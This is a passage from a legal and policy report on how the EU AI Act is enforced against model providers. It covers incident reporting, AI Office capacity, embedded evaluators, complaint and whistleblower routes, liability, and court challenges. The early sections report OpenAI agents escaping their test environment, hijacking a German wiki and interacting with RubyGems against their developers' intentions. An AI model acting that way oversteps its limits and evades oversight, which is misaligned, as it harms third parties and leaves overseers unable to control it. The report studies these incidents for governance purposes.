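The Commission would not say when it received OpenAI's incident report. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Reuters established that OpenAI's leadership knew about the incident weeks before the company acknowledged it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, adds that unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but did not say when it learned of the incident.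 The reporting system worked at least in part if OpenAI sent the report before the press became interested, but if it did so only afterwards, the Commission may have learned about the incident from journalists.

The deadline is also hard to determine. Nolan attributes deadlines of two and 15 days to Article 55, but they come from the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, and they depend on the kind of harm. The Next Web notes that nobody had stolen anything and no one had demonstrated measurable harm, so none of the deadlines clearly applied.

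Suppose the US company's agents did something similar and the company learned of their role on 10 August 2027. If the incident had caused serious harm to property, the company's first report would be due by 25 August. If the agents had only behaved in ways nobody intended, the incident might not count as serious, and the company might have no duty to report it.

OpenAI made a similar point in its defence. Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) quotes the company as writing that it and others "do not yet have a clear standard for how to report misalignment", meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI promised to publish a framework within weeks and, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, was working with dozens of government agencies. The company is right that the code's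 deadlines depend on harm, but the code doesn't prevent companies from reporting a worrying incident before it causes any. A standard OpenAI wrote for itself would also be voluntary, and the company could change it.

The Commission was clearer about another incident, in May 2026, when OpenAI's models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission admitted that OpenAI had not submitted the report that the AI Act required. The duty to report already applied in May, before enforcement began.

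The system depends heavily on providers noticing incidents and deciding that they are serious. Outside researchers, not the AI Office, uncovered the agents' use of the wiki. They also found that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and inferred that employees had noticed it and intervened. If that inference is right, OpenAI already knew about the activity, so better monitoring alone would not have solved the problem.

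Even so, the Commission obtained information under the EU rules that two members of the US House of Representatives had failed to get. Nolan reports that they asked OpenAI after the July incident whether it knew of any similar incidents, and that the company refused to answer. No US law required it to disclose them.

### The Commission's warning in September

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier made his remark about recalling models on 11 September, the day researchers published their findings about RubyGems. He also said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to talk publicly about recalls in connection with specific incidents.

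The threat of a recall matters less if the model was never on sale. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for its July incident was an internal research model it had never released. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has fixed the problem or replaced the model. He wants regulators to specify what they can require to prevent further incidents, possibly including limits on a model's internet access until the provider solves the safety problem.

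The Commission argues that the duties apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. This argument is persuasive for a model that the company is preparing for the EU market, but weaker for one it never supplies to anyone, because the Act mainly regulates products placed on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the office's powers apply to unreleased models. MLex (2026) reported that lawmakers and legal experts were asking whether the law needed an update to cover models in testing.

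### Whether the AI Office has enough people

In June 2026, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that, according to Virkkunen, the office had about 140 staff, about 40 of whom worked on AI safety. The following month, Stan reported 36 people in the evaluation unit. The figures of 40 and 36 are close, so they may describe the same team counted at different times or in different ways.

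Both numbers are small for the work. More than 30 companies received requests in August, so the safety unit has little more than one person per company, though other staff presumably handle the answers about copyright. The safety unit's staff also have to read model and incident reports, prepare evaluations and follow a field whose leading models change every few months.

ENISA and the Commission's own cybersecurity unit support the office, and Mätzler reports that the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to help with testing and evaluation. One adviser can improve the choice and quality of tests but cannot run many of them. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office needs more money, more technical experts and firm political support from the Commission so that it can act without delay.

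### Putting evaluators inside the companies

The AI Office is also considering how outside evaluators could work inside AI companies. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, announced an online workshop on "embedded evaluations" for January 2027. In these evaluations, qualified independent people receive employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

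The workshop will cover practical questions that could decide whether the idea works:

- whether evaluators should see internal-only models, training data, monitoring systems and incident records
- who should judge evaluators' qualifications, and whether the AI Office could grade them
- what evaluators may publish, including about any access the company refused
- when a company may delay or redact their findings, and for how long

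An evaluator embedded at the hypothetical US company might notice a hacking test that the research team had filed as an experiment and left out of an answer to the Commission. An evaluator with only API access would have almost no chance of finding it.

But a company that invites evaluators in can also limit them. After its July incident, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, and set the terms of their review. According to Nolan, the review covered roughly the week of the breach, and the researchers had only a few days at the company's offices. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told her that such groups need the goodwill of the companies they investigate to keep their access.

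Rules from the AI Office on access and publication would reduce that dependence. But a company could still choose a friendly evaluator unless someone else chose the evaluator or the office set strict standards for the choice.

Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading labs. These teams would be more independent than invited evaluators because public employees would not need a company's goodwill for their next contract. But the EU would have to find and pay them, and the AI Office already has few experts to spare. The Commission can demand employee-level access for a particular evaluation, but a permanent presence would probably need the company's consent or a new law.

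### Von der Leyen's call for pacing

On 16 September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called in her State of the Union address for "pacing" the development of the most advanced models. She said she would bring leading AI labs together to discuss how to do this, and promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

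The Commission president's call followed an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which argued that safety research needed time to catch up. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed the idea, as had Elon Musk. On this subject, she and several of the companies she supervises publicly wanted much the same thing.

It is less clear what the EU would do about it. Asked about Amodei's proposal that same week, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. That may be true of safeguards for individual models, but the AI Act contains no general power to slow the whole industry. Voluntary talks could help the companies agree on common limits, which none of them wants to adopt alone. The talks would also give the companies a large say in those limits.

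### Pressure from Washington

Most of the leading providers are American, so strict enforcement of the AI Act would fall mainly on US companies. The Next Web reported in September that the US had increasingly treated European technology rules as a trade issue. Digital Watch had warned in January that stricter enforcement of the training-data rules could increase tension between the US and the EU.

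It is hard to tell how much this pressure affects the AI Office. The risk of a trade dispute could make the Commission hesitate over a large fine without anyone writing that down. There is some public evidence against a general retreat. The July 2026 amendments delayed other parts of the Act but left the duties of model providers unchanged, and the Commission sent its first requests for information within a month of getting its powers. But a request for information burdens a company much less than a fine, so sending one is not a hard test of the Commission's resolve.

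A US government order in June was a more direct form of US influence. For about two weeks, it prevented Anthropic from offering Mythos 5 to any foreign national, including its own employees abroad. If a similar order applied to the invented US company while the Commission was demanding access under Article 92, the company might have to break either US or EU law. It could ask the Commission to delay the evaluation, but the AI Act contains no express exception for such conflicts.

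### Whether companies have too much influence

Critics argue that AI companies help define the standards they are judged by. Martino Lena, for example, accepts that the AI Office needs access to models, but argues that providers still decide much of what counts as "safe", as a conclusive evaluation or as enough testing. These decisions involve value judgments, though they can look purely technical.

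One of her examples is OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused dangerous tasks in a capability test, and the testers could not tell whether it could have done them. OpenAI disclosed that it counted refusals as successes, which is the more cautious choice because it assumes the model was capable. Another company could count refusals as failures and report a much lower score for a similar model. If a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30, it scores 70% under OpenAI's method and 40% under the other.

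The usual argument for involving AI companies in writing the code of practice is that regulators need their knowledge. Developers know how they trained their models, which tests give misleading results and which safeguards are practical. A code written without them could require tests that do not work. The AI Office is also too small to develop every method itself, and independent evaluators often rely on the companies for access to models.

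This reply is convincing on how to test a model. It is much less convincing on how much risk the public should accept, because a developer's technical knowledge gives it no special authority on that question and it has a financial interest in the answer. The code currently leaves both kinds of decision largely to the provider, which must justify them in writing.

The Commission rejected the industry's request to leave out compute spent on private synthetic data, and it kept employee-level access in its rules on evaluations despite industry objections. The record therefore does not support the strongest charge, that companies simply write their own rules. Companies have more influence over how the rules work in practice, because they choose their own risk tiers and tests and, as the wiki incident showed, can make the first decision about what to report.

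Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's development where providers have to make such value judgements. Each provider would explain its choice at each point, so that the office and outsiders could compare companies without the office having to prescribe the right answer. This improvement would take little effort, and it would have made the difference in scoring refusals easy to see. It would still rely on companies to describe their choices honestly, so the office would need to check some descriptions against internal records.

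## Complaints, alerts and lawsuits by people outside the company

Outsiders sometimes uncover problems with a model, as researchers did with the wiki that OpenAI's agents used. What outsiders can do about a suspected breach depends on their relationship to the provider:

| Who | What they can start | Can it concern a model provider's duties? | What the AI Office owes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that build AI systems on a model | Complaint under Article 89(2) | Yes | Notice if the complaint is ineligible; a chance to give their views before a case opened on their complaint closes |
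| Scientific panel | Qualified alert under Article 90 | Yes | A decision within two weeks of a complete alert |
| National authorities | Request to act | Yes | No fixed deadline for models; a reply within four months for AI systems |
| Members of the public and organisations | Complaint under Article 85 | No, only AI systems | Notice if the complaint is outside its remit |
| Staff and others who work with a provider | Whistleblower report | Yes | Confidential handling |

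### Companies that build on a model

The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets downstream providers complain that a model provider has infringed Articles 53 to 55. The complainant emails a signed form, in any official EU language, to the AI Office. The complainant must explain why it counts as a downstream provider. Under *Article 89*, it must also give the model provider's point of contact, describe the facts, name the provisions concerned and explain why it thinks the model provider broke them.

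The complainant does not have to show that the breach harmed it, which could matter for copyright. A newspaper publisher that has built a chatbot for its readers on the US company's model could complain about the company's copyright policy, because the publisher is a downstream provider. A photographer whose pictures the company used for training could complain only if she had also built a product on the model.

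Article 89(2) of the AI Act allows complaints about any infringement of the Act, but the Commission accepts only those about Articles 53 to 55. A provider that fails to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model breaches Article 52, so a complaint about that failure would fall outside what the Commission accepts.

The complainant gets a reference number, and the AI Office tells it if the complaint is ineligible. Neither Article 89 nor the implementing regulation sets a deadline for dealing with an eligible complaint. Under the regulation, the European Commission "may" open a case that could lead to a fine. If it opens one because of a complaint and later wants to close it without a fine, it must first let the complainant give its views. Complainants don't have this right if their complaint never leads to a case.

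Complaining also carries a commercial risk because the form is not anonymous. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the provider can see the file when it defends itself, and that the Commission keeps personal data from the complaint for ten years after closing the file. Anyone who volunteers documents for a case about fines also agrees that the Commission may disclose them under its rules on access to the file. A complainant should mark its business secrets before sending anything.

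### The scientific panel

The panel can issue a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members to approve an alert, currently 31 of 60. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against, unless the panel uses a procedure that counts silence as consent, which the regulation allows. Under Article 90 (text on ai-act-law.eu), the alert must give the provider's point of contact, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

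The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or order measures. If it decides against all three, it closes the alert. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, so the office can extend the process by asking for more information. The office must give the panel reasons if it refuses to request information from a provider on the panel's behalf, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert.

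The panel can also help outsiders who have no complaint route of their own. If at least three members ask, the chair may arrange a hearing where outsiders give evidence, and the conclusions must be made public. For example, an independent researcher who found a way to make the US company's model plan cyberattacks couldn't use the downstream channel. She could send her results to panel members and offer to speak at a hearing, but the panel would not have to act on the results.

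No qualified alert was publicly known as of early December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, last updated on 5 November, mentions none, although the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models. The panel met again on 23 November, for the first time in person, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel could still have issued an unpublished alert, because the regulation does not expressly require the panel or the office to publish them.

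### National authorities

When a national authority asks the Commission to act against a model provider, the AI Act sets no general deadline for an answer.

The rules are stricter for AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as the US company's chatbot. Besides setting the four-month deadline, the European Parliament and Council required the office to take "utmost account" of a national authority's request. If the office acts, it must also report major developments to the country's single point of contact. Requests must also go through that contact, which is a problem for countries that have not named one.

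National authorities can also ask for the scientific panel's help with their investigations. The AI Office decides on such requests within two weeks and must give reasons for a refusal. The panel's help could be valuable to a small authority that has no AI specialists.

### Members of the public

Article 85 of the *EU AI Act* lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement of any provision of the Act complain to "the relevant market surveillance authority". However, the Commission supervises model providers under separate articles, not as a market surveillance authority, and those articles give only downstream providers a right to complain.

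The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* follows this division. It accepts complaints about AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but not about breaches of Articles 53 to 55. Its legal basis is the Omnibus, which expressly allows the office to use its powers over these systems after an Article 85 complaint. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, affected people, consumers, companies and public interest organisations can use the tool. Complainants must identify themselves, name the country where the incident occurred and describe the suspected breach in detail.

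A user could complain through the tool if the US company's chatbot did not tell people they were talking to an AI, because that duty concerns the system. The user could not use the tool to complain that the company had skipped required safety tests of the underlying model. The AI Office could still investigate the model if a complaint about the chatbot revealed a problem with it.

Under Article 85, authorities must take complaints into account in their market surveillance, but this does not entitle complainants to an investigation or a decision. The AI Office tells people if their complaint is outside its remit, and with their consent it may pass the complaint to a national authority.

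Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a separate right to an explanation. According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, this right covers individual decisions based on the high-risk systems in Annex III, which include recruitment tools. A rejected job applicant would have to ask the supermarket chain that used the tool for an explanation, and the US company would have no duty to the applicant under this article.

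Civil society groups can also raise general concerns through the Act's advisory forum, which has commercial and non-commercial members. Uuk reports that on 16 November 2026 the AI Office updated the forum on its enforcement work. The forum gives advice and does not decide individual complaints.

### Staff and whistleblowers

The AI Office launched its whistleblower tool in late November 2025. It is for people with a professional connection to a provider, including employees, contractors, shareholders and managers (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Unlike the public tool, it covers breaches by model providers. People can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

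Legal protection for whistleblowers came about eight months later. Article 87 applies the EU's whistleblower directive, Directive (EU) 2019/1937, to reports of AI Act infringements. It had no early start date, so it took effect on 2 August 2026, which is also the date in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). According to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, the Commission acknowledged that people who used the tool before then risked retaliation. Some of them may have been protected anyway, because the directive already covered areas such as product safety and data protection.

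The directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true. Their employer may not dismiss, demote or otherwise punish them for it. If a whistleblower suffers such treatment after reporting, the employer must prove that it had another reason.

The directive protects people who go straight to the press only in certain cases, such as when there is an imminent danger to the public or when reporting to an authority would risk retaliation. The OpenAI employees who spoke to Reuters about the wiki incident would have had to meet one of these conditions to rely on the directive.

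Legal protection also depends on location, because the directive works through the national laws of EU countries. An engineer at the US company's Madrid office could ask a Spanish court to overturn her dismissal. Her colleague in California could use the same reporting tool, but he would probably struggle to rely on EU law if the company fired him, so anonymity may protect him more than the law does.

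### Collective actions by consumer bodies

None of these routes leads to compensation, so people who have suffered a loss need to go to a national court. Directive (EU) 2020/1828 lets approved consumer organisations and public bodies sue on behalf of many consumers at once. Article 110 of the AI Act added the Act to the list of laws that these lawsuits can enforce. Under the Omnibus, Article 110 has applied since 27 July 2026.

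A consumer body can ask for an order to stop an infringement that harms, or may harm, consumers' collective interests. It does not have to prove that anyone lost money or that the company was at fault. It can also seek redress, such as compensation or refunds, but only if another law gives consumers a right to it, because the AI Act contains no general right to damages.

These actions suit breaches that consumers experience directly, such as a chatbot that hides that it is an AI. They are harder to use against a model provider. If the US company gave software firms poor documentation, a consumer body would struggle to show how this affected consumers. A case about weak safety testing would be stronger, because the resulting model might endanger its users.

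The company would probably also argue that a national court cannot rule on a model provider's duties, because Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers to enforce them. The consumer body could reply that Article 110 covers the whole Act, including Chapter V. That seems the better reading, since "exclusive" can mean that other regulators may not intervene but courts still may. The Court of Justice would have to settle the question.

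### Claims for defective products

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Under the directive, someone with a plausible claim can also ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant documents. The court must presume a defect if the company disobeys the order, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. It is unsettled whether Article 55 counts as such a requirement, but a Commission decision that a provider had infringed it would be strong evidence either way.

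Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. The directive mostly excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. Suppose the US company's chatbot, using its new tool for running programs, deletes files from users' computers. Someone who loses family photographs could claim the cost of recovering them, but a freelance designer who loses only clients' files could not, nor could a company that loses its accounts.

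A claimant may not have to sue in the United States. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive also makes its importer or authorised representative in the EU liable. The definition of a representative seems broad enough to include those that model providers must appoint under Article 54. If so, these representatives take on a much larger financial risk than one would expect from their duty to keep documents.

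A model can also count as a component of someone else's product. If another firm built a health app on the US company's model and a defect in the model led to a patient's injury, the patient could sue both companies.

### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

The Product Liability Directive does not cover discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make fault-based claims easier. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect lawmakers to agree.

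Under the proposal, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing damage. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. Individuals and companies could have used both rules, which would have applied to any damage that national law recognises.

Without the directive, these claims depend on each country's law. Equal-treatment laws, which often ease the burden of proof, may help a job applicant who suspects that the Spanish firm's tool discriminated against her. A business that loses money because of a faulty chatbot may have to prove how the developer was careless, using records that only the developer has.

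The withdrawal matters less for model providers than for companies that sell high-risk systems, because the proposed power to order disclosure concerned those systems. The Commission wrote the proposal before the AI Act had rules for general-purpose models. Even if lawmakers had adopted it, someone harmed by a model in an ordinary chatbot would have had trouble getting the developer's test results.

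### A worked example of inadequate documentation

Suppose the Spanish firm plans to launch its recruitment tool in January 2028, after the high-risk rules start to apply. The US company's documentation omits where the training data came from and how the company selected it. Annex XII requires this information, and the firm needs it to check the tool for bias.

On 1 September 2027 the firm asks for the missing information in writing. If the US company has signed the code's transparency chapter, it has committed to answer such requests within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances. By 15 September no answer has arrived, and the firm considers its options:

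| Route | Would it work? |
|---|---|
| Downstream complaint | Yes, but with no deadline for a result |
| Spanish market surveillance authority | Possibly later, if the authority investigates the tool and needs the information |
| Public complaints tool | No, it excludes Article 53 |
| Whistleblower tool | Probably not, since the firm is only a customer |
| Product liability claim | No, the firm is not an individual |
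| Claim for breach of contract | Yes, if the contract promises the documentation |

The downstream complaint is the natural choice. The firm should attach its contract, a short description of the tool, its request of 1 September and a list of the missing items. The breach should be easy to prove, because the AI Office can compare the documentation with Annex XII. Article 89 does not prohibit a provider from ending a complainant's contract. If other customers have the same problem, they could complain together, which would make it harder for the US company to single one out.

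But the firm can't count on a result before January. It should start testing another company's model at the same time, and delay the launch if it cannot check the tool properly. A successful complaint might lead the Commission to order better documentation or impose a fine, but it would not compensate the firm. The firm would have to seek compensation through the contract claim, which may be subject to a liability cap or have to go to a US court.

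Going to the Spanish authority first is less attractive. The authority would probably ask the AI Office for help only while investigating the recruitment tool, so the firm would be inviting questions about its own compliance.

### Whether harmed people should have a right to a decision

Someone harmed by a model can't oblige the Commission to decide whether the provider broke the law. Complainants have stronger rights under some other EU laws. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a person who complains to a data protection authority can go to court if the authority ignores the complaint or doesn't update them within three months. In competition cases, the Commission must adopt a formal decision if it rejects a complaint from someone with a legitimate interest. Whether outsiders can challenge the Commission's inaction under the AI Act depends on the EU courts' rules on standing.

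There are good reasons for central enforcement without such a right. A single regulator can apply the same standard to a model everywhere, and correcting the model once helps every user. Investigating a model also takes scarce expertise, and the AI Office's small safety team could spend most of its time writing rejections if each of a chatbot's millions of users could demand a reasoned decision.

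These reasons justify letting the office choose its cases, but they don't justify refusing most people's complaints about models. Members of the public sometimes have evidence that the office lacks, and reading a complaint takes much less work than deciding it. The present rules can also produce arbitrary results, because they let a software firm complain about a missing safety test that never affected it but don't let a person injured by the same model complain.

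Outsiders also find it hard to judge whether the office is doing its job. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei criticised the EU for learning of OpenAI's July incident from a company blog post. Commission officials said OpenAI had told them before it went public. Without a published account of when OpenAI's report arrived, outsiders could not easily check who was right. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement.

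It would be better to open the complaint form for models to everyone and reserve reasoned replies for downstream providers and people who can show that a model harmed them. The deadline for these replies could be based on the four-month deadline that already applies to national authorities' requests about AI systems. The office could still decline to investigate, but it would have to explain why. This would take staff time, so it would work only if the Commission gave the office more people.

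## Taking the Commission to the EU courts

A company that disagrees with a Commission decision under the AI Act can ask the General Court to annul it under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2012). Technology companies already bring such actions against decisions under the EU's platform laws, and Apple lost one in July 2026 (Digital Journal, *Apple loses challenge against EU digital competition rules*, 2026). The EU courts do not appear to have ruled on the AI Act's rules for model providers yet, so the best guide is case law from other fields, above all competition law.

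### Which acts a company can challenge

Article 263 excludes recommendations and opinions from judicial review. The main test for whether other acts can be challenged comes from the Court of Justice's *International Business Machines Corporation v Commission of the European Communities* (1981). In December 1980, the Commission told IBM that it was opening a case over abuse of a dominant position, and enclosed its written objections. IBM asked the Court to annul both steps, but the Court dismissed the action as inadmissible.

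The Court held that a company can challenge a measure only if it has binding legal effects and brings about "a distinct change in his legal position". In a procedure with several stages, that normally means the final decision. A company can challenge an earlier step only if that step has such effects and also concludes a separate procedure. The form of the measure does not matter, so the Commission cannot prevent a challenge to a binding order by calling it a letter.

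IBM had argued that the objections forced it to defend itself and restarted the limitation period for fines. The Court treated these as ordinary effects of any procedural step. It added that IBM could raise any defects in the early steps later, in an action against the final decision.

Applied to the AI Act, the test gives these results:

| Commission act | Can the provider challenge it? |
|---|---|
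| Rejection of arguments against classification | Probably |
| Designation | Yes |
| Refusal to reassess a designation | Probably, if the provider gave new reasons |
| Publication on the list of systemic-risk models | Usually not |
| Request for information | Probably, but unsettled |
| Decision demanding access to a model | Yes |
| Corrective measure under Article 93 | Yes |
| Interim measure | Yes |
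| Opening of a fine case, or preliminary findings | No |
| Fine | Yes |
| Guidelines | No |

Designations, access decisions, corrective measures, interim measures and fines are the clearest examples of acts that can be challenged in the EU courts, because each imposes a duty or a penalty. Corrective measures do so even though Article 93 calls them requests.

It is less clear whether a provider can challenge a request for information. In competition law, a company can challenge a formal decision demanding information but not a "simple request", which is what the AI Office called its first requests. But the AI Act allows a fine for not answering a request, so a provider has a good argument that the request is binding. The Commission could reply that the only fines Article 91 requires a request to mention are those for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, which would make it look more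 like a simple request. Until a court decides, a provider that objects should answer on time and sue at the same time.

A **refusal to reassess** a designation leaves it in place, so the Commission could argue that the refusal only confirms the earlier decision. EU courts do not hear challenges to confirmatory measures, according to a case summary on Lexploria, a legal research database. But Article 52(5) requires the provider to give new reasons and the Commission to take them into account. If the Commission ignored real changes since the designation, its refusal would be a new decision on new facts. The court could then require the Commission to consider the request properly, though probably not to carry out the reassessment.

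Publication on the list usually adds nothing to an existing classification, so providers usually cannot challenge the publication itself. In the Court of Justice's *Jean-Marc Bosman v Commission of the European Communities* (1991), the footballer could not challenge a Commission statement that only took note of what a private association planned to do. There are two likely exceptions. If the Commission listed a model it had never dealt with before, the provider could argue that the listing was in substance a decision. A provider could also challenge a refusal to keep a trade secret out of the published entry.

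**Guidelines** do not bind providers. In a similar case, *Vereniging Prodifarma e.a. v Commission of the European Communities* (1990), the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) held that a Commissioner's letter giving an opinion on an agreement had no binding effects. Guidelines can still help a provider in court, because the Court of Justice held in *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005) that the Commission may not depart from its own published rules of practice without reasons compatible with equal treatment.

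### When the law itself classifies the model

A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP enters the stricter class without a Commission decision, so its provider has nothing to challenge at first. The US company has a decision to challenge only because it sent arguments with its notice and the Commission rejected them on 1 June 2027.

The Commission might still argue that the rejection changed nothing, because the model was already in the class and the duties had never stopped. Case T-18/97, summarised on the legal database BAILII, offers some support. The court held that a decision withdrawing companies' immunity from fines could have binding effects only if the companies actually had that immunity. By analogy, the US company had no exemption for the Commission to withdraw.

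The company has the better argument, though. A rejection is the Commission's final answer in a procedure that Article 52 creates for this one question, and a favourable answer would have freed the company from the Article 55 duties. The court would probably also want to avoid leaving the company without a remedy, since Article 47 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees one. The Court of Justice of the European Union's recent ruling in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026) also supports the company. The Court held that WhatsApp could challenge a binding decision of the EU's data protection board because the board had definitively settled every issue before it, even though an Irish authority still had to adopt the final decision and the fine.

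A provider that notifies without arguments and changes its mind later is in a much worse position. It has no rejection to challenge, and the Commission need not answer a later request for a decision. The provider might then have to stop meeting the stricter duties, wait for a fine or an order, and argue in court that its model never belonged in the class. That is a poor way to settle a legal question, because a provider that guesses wrong is penalised. A company with a plausible case should therefore include its arguments in the notice, even if it expects to lose.

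### The deadline

Under Article 263, a company has two months from the day the Commission notifies it of the decision. The rules of procedure of the General Court (2015) add ten days "on account of distance", which everyone gets, even a company based next door to the court. For the rejection that the Commission notified on 1 June 2027, the count is:

- 1 June: the company receives the decision
- 1 August: the two months end
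- 11 August: the ten extra days end, and with them the right to sue

The company must file by midnight, Luxembourg time, on Wednesday 11 August. The deadline is not extended because 1 August is a Sunday, since a weekend extends the period only if the last of the ten extra days falls on it. The court's summer break does not pause the period either. The General Court counted the same way in a case reproduced on Lexploria, where the applicant received a decision on 19 September 2016 and the period expired at midnight on 29 November.

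The company needs an independent lawyer who may practise before a court in the EU or the wider European Economic Area, so its own legal department cannot file the case. The company must include all its arguments in the application, because the court normally accepts new ones later only if they are based on facts or law that came to light during the case.

Asking the Commission to reconsider does not extend the deadline. If the company sent a letter in July and got a refusal in September, the refusal would probably only confirm the decision of 1 June, and the deadline for challenging that decision would have passed.

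When the Commission publishes an act in the Official Journal instead of notifying it, the period for challenging it starts at the end of the fourteenth day after publication. The Commission's implementing regulation on evaluations and fine cases appeared on 21 July 2026, so the last day to challenge it directly was 14 October 2026.

### What the company can argue

Article 263 lists four grounds. The US company could use them as follows:

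| Ground | Possible argument |
|---|---|
| Lack of competence | The Commission used a power that the AI Act does not give it |
| Infringement of an essential procedural requirement | The Commission did not send a draft decision first, or gave no adequate reasons |
| Infringement of the Treaties or of any rule of law relating to their application | The Commission demanded arguments "manifestly" calling the presumption into question, while Article 52 asks only that they be sufficiently substantiated |
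| Misuse of powers | The Commission classified the model to gain leverage in a trade dispute |

The third ground is the broadest and includes factual errors and breaches of principles such as proportionality and equal treatment. Misuse of powers rarely succeeds, because the company has to show what the Commission's real purpose was.

Judges give the Commission some leeway on technical questions but still check its work. In *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that courts must examine whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough to support the conclusion. The US company would have a strong case if the Commission had compared its model with rivals on two coding benchmarks and ignored twenty others, but a weak one if the Commission had weighed all the tests and given coding more importance than the company would like.

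The court judges a decision on the facts as they stood when the Commission took it. Test results from July 2027 would therefore do little to undermine a decision taken on 1 June, so a provider has good reason to send the Commission all its evidence beforehand.

### What the company gets if it wins

If the court annuls an act, the act is normally void from the date of its adoption, though the court can limit this effect, according to *EU Law in Action* (2020), course material from the Portuguese law firm Cruz Vilaça Advogados.

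Annulment helps some providers more than others. If the court annuls an Article 52(4) designation, the model is treated as if it had never been in the stricter class, because only the designation put it there. If the court annuls the rejection of the US company's arguments, the presumption still applies because the model is still above 10^25 FLOP. The court cannot classify the model itself, so the Commission has to examine the arguments again and could reject them again with better reasons. The company would gain most from a judgment on substance, for instance that the Commission had used too strict a standard, because this would bind the Commission in its second decision.

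Judges have more power over fines. Article 261 of the Treaty allows EU regulations to give the Court "unlimited jurisdiction" over penalties. Article 101(5) of the AI Act does this, so the judges can replace the Commission's figure with their own. If the Commission fined the US company €45 million, the Court could cancel the fine, cut it to €20 million or raise it to as much as €60 million, the company's legal maximum. Increases are rare, but they are a risk for a company with a weak case.

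The court's unlimited jurisdiction covers only the fine. If the Commission also ordered the company to add safeguards, the court could annul that order but not rewrite it. The company has to explain what is wrong with the fine and support its objections with evidence, because the judges raise only the few points that they are required to raise themselves.

### Complying while the case runs

Under Article 278 of the Treaty, suing the Commission does not suspend its decision. The company has to comply in the meantime unless the court suspends the decision or orders another interim measure under Article 279. The president of the General Court normally decides requests for these measures, and can grant provisional relief within days if waiting for the Commission's reply would defeat the purpose of the request.

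To have the Commission's action suspended, a company has to show an arguable case and urgency, meaning that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. Losing money is usually not enough, because money can be repaid. The court's president then weighs the company's interests against the public's. In 1981, IBM asked the Court to suspend the Commission's procedure, and the president refused.

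The chances depend on the act:

- **Access to the weights.** The company could argue that it cannot undo a leak. The Commission would answer that its experts have a duty of confidentiality, and could offer to work on the company's own servers. The result would probably depend on how good those precautions were.
- **Withdrawal from the market.** Losing all EU customers for two years might cause irreparable harm, but the president would have to set that against a possible danger to the public.
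- **A fine.** The Commission generally accepts a bank guarantee instead of payment while a case is pending, so a suspension is seldom necessary.
- **The rejection of arguments.** Suspending a refusal does not grant what the Commission refused. The company would still have a systemic-risk model, so it would need a separate interim order releasing it from the duties. A president would hesitate to grant one.

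The US company still has to evaluate the model, report incidents and protect the weights while the judges review its classification. An annulment action would therefore mostly affect its obligations in later years.

### When somebody else wants to sue

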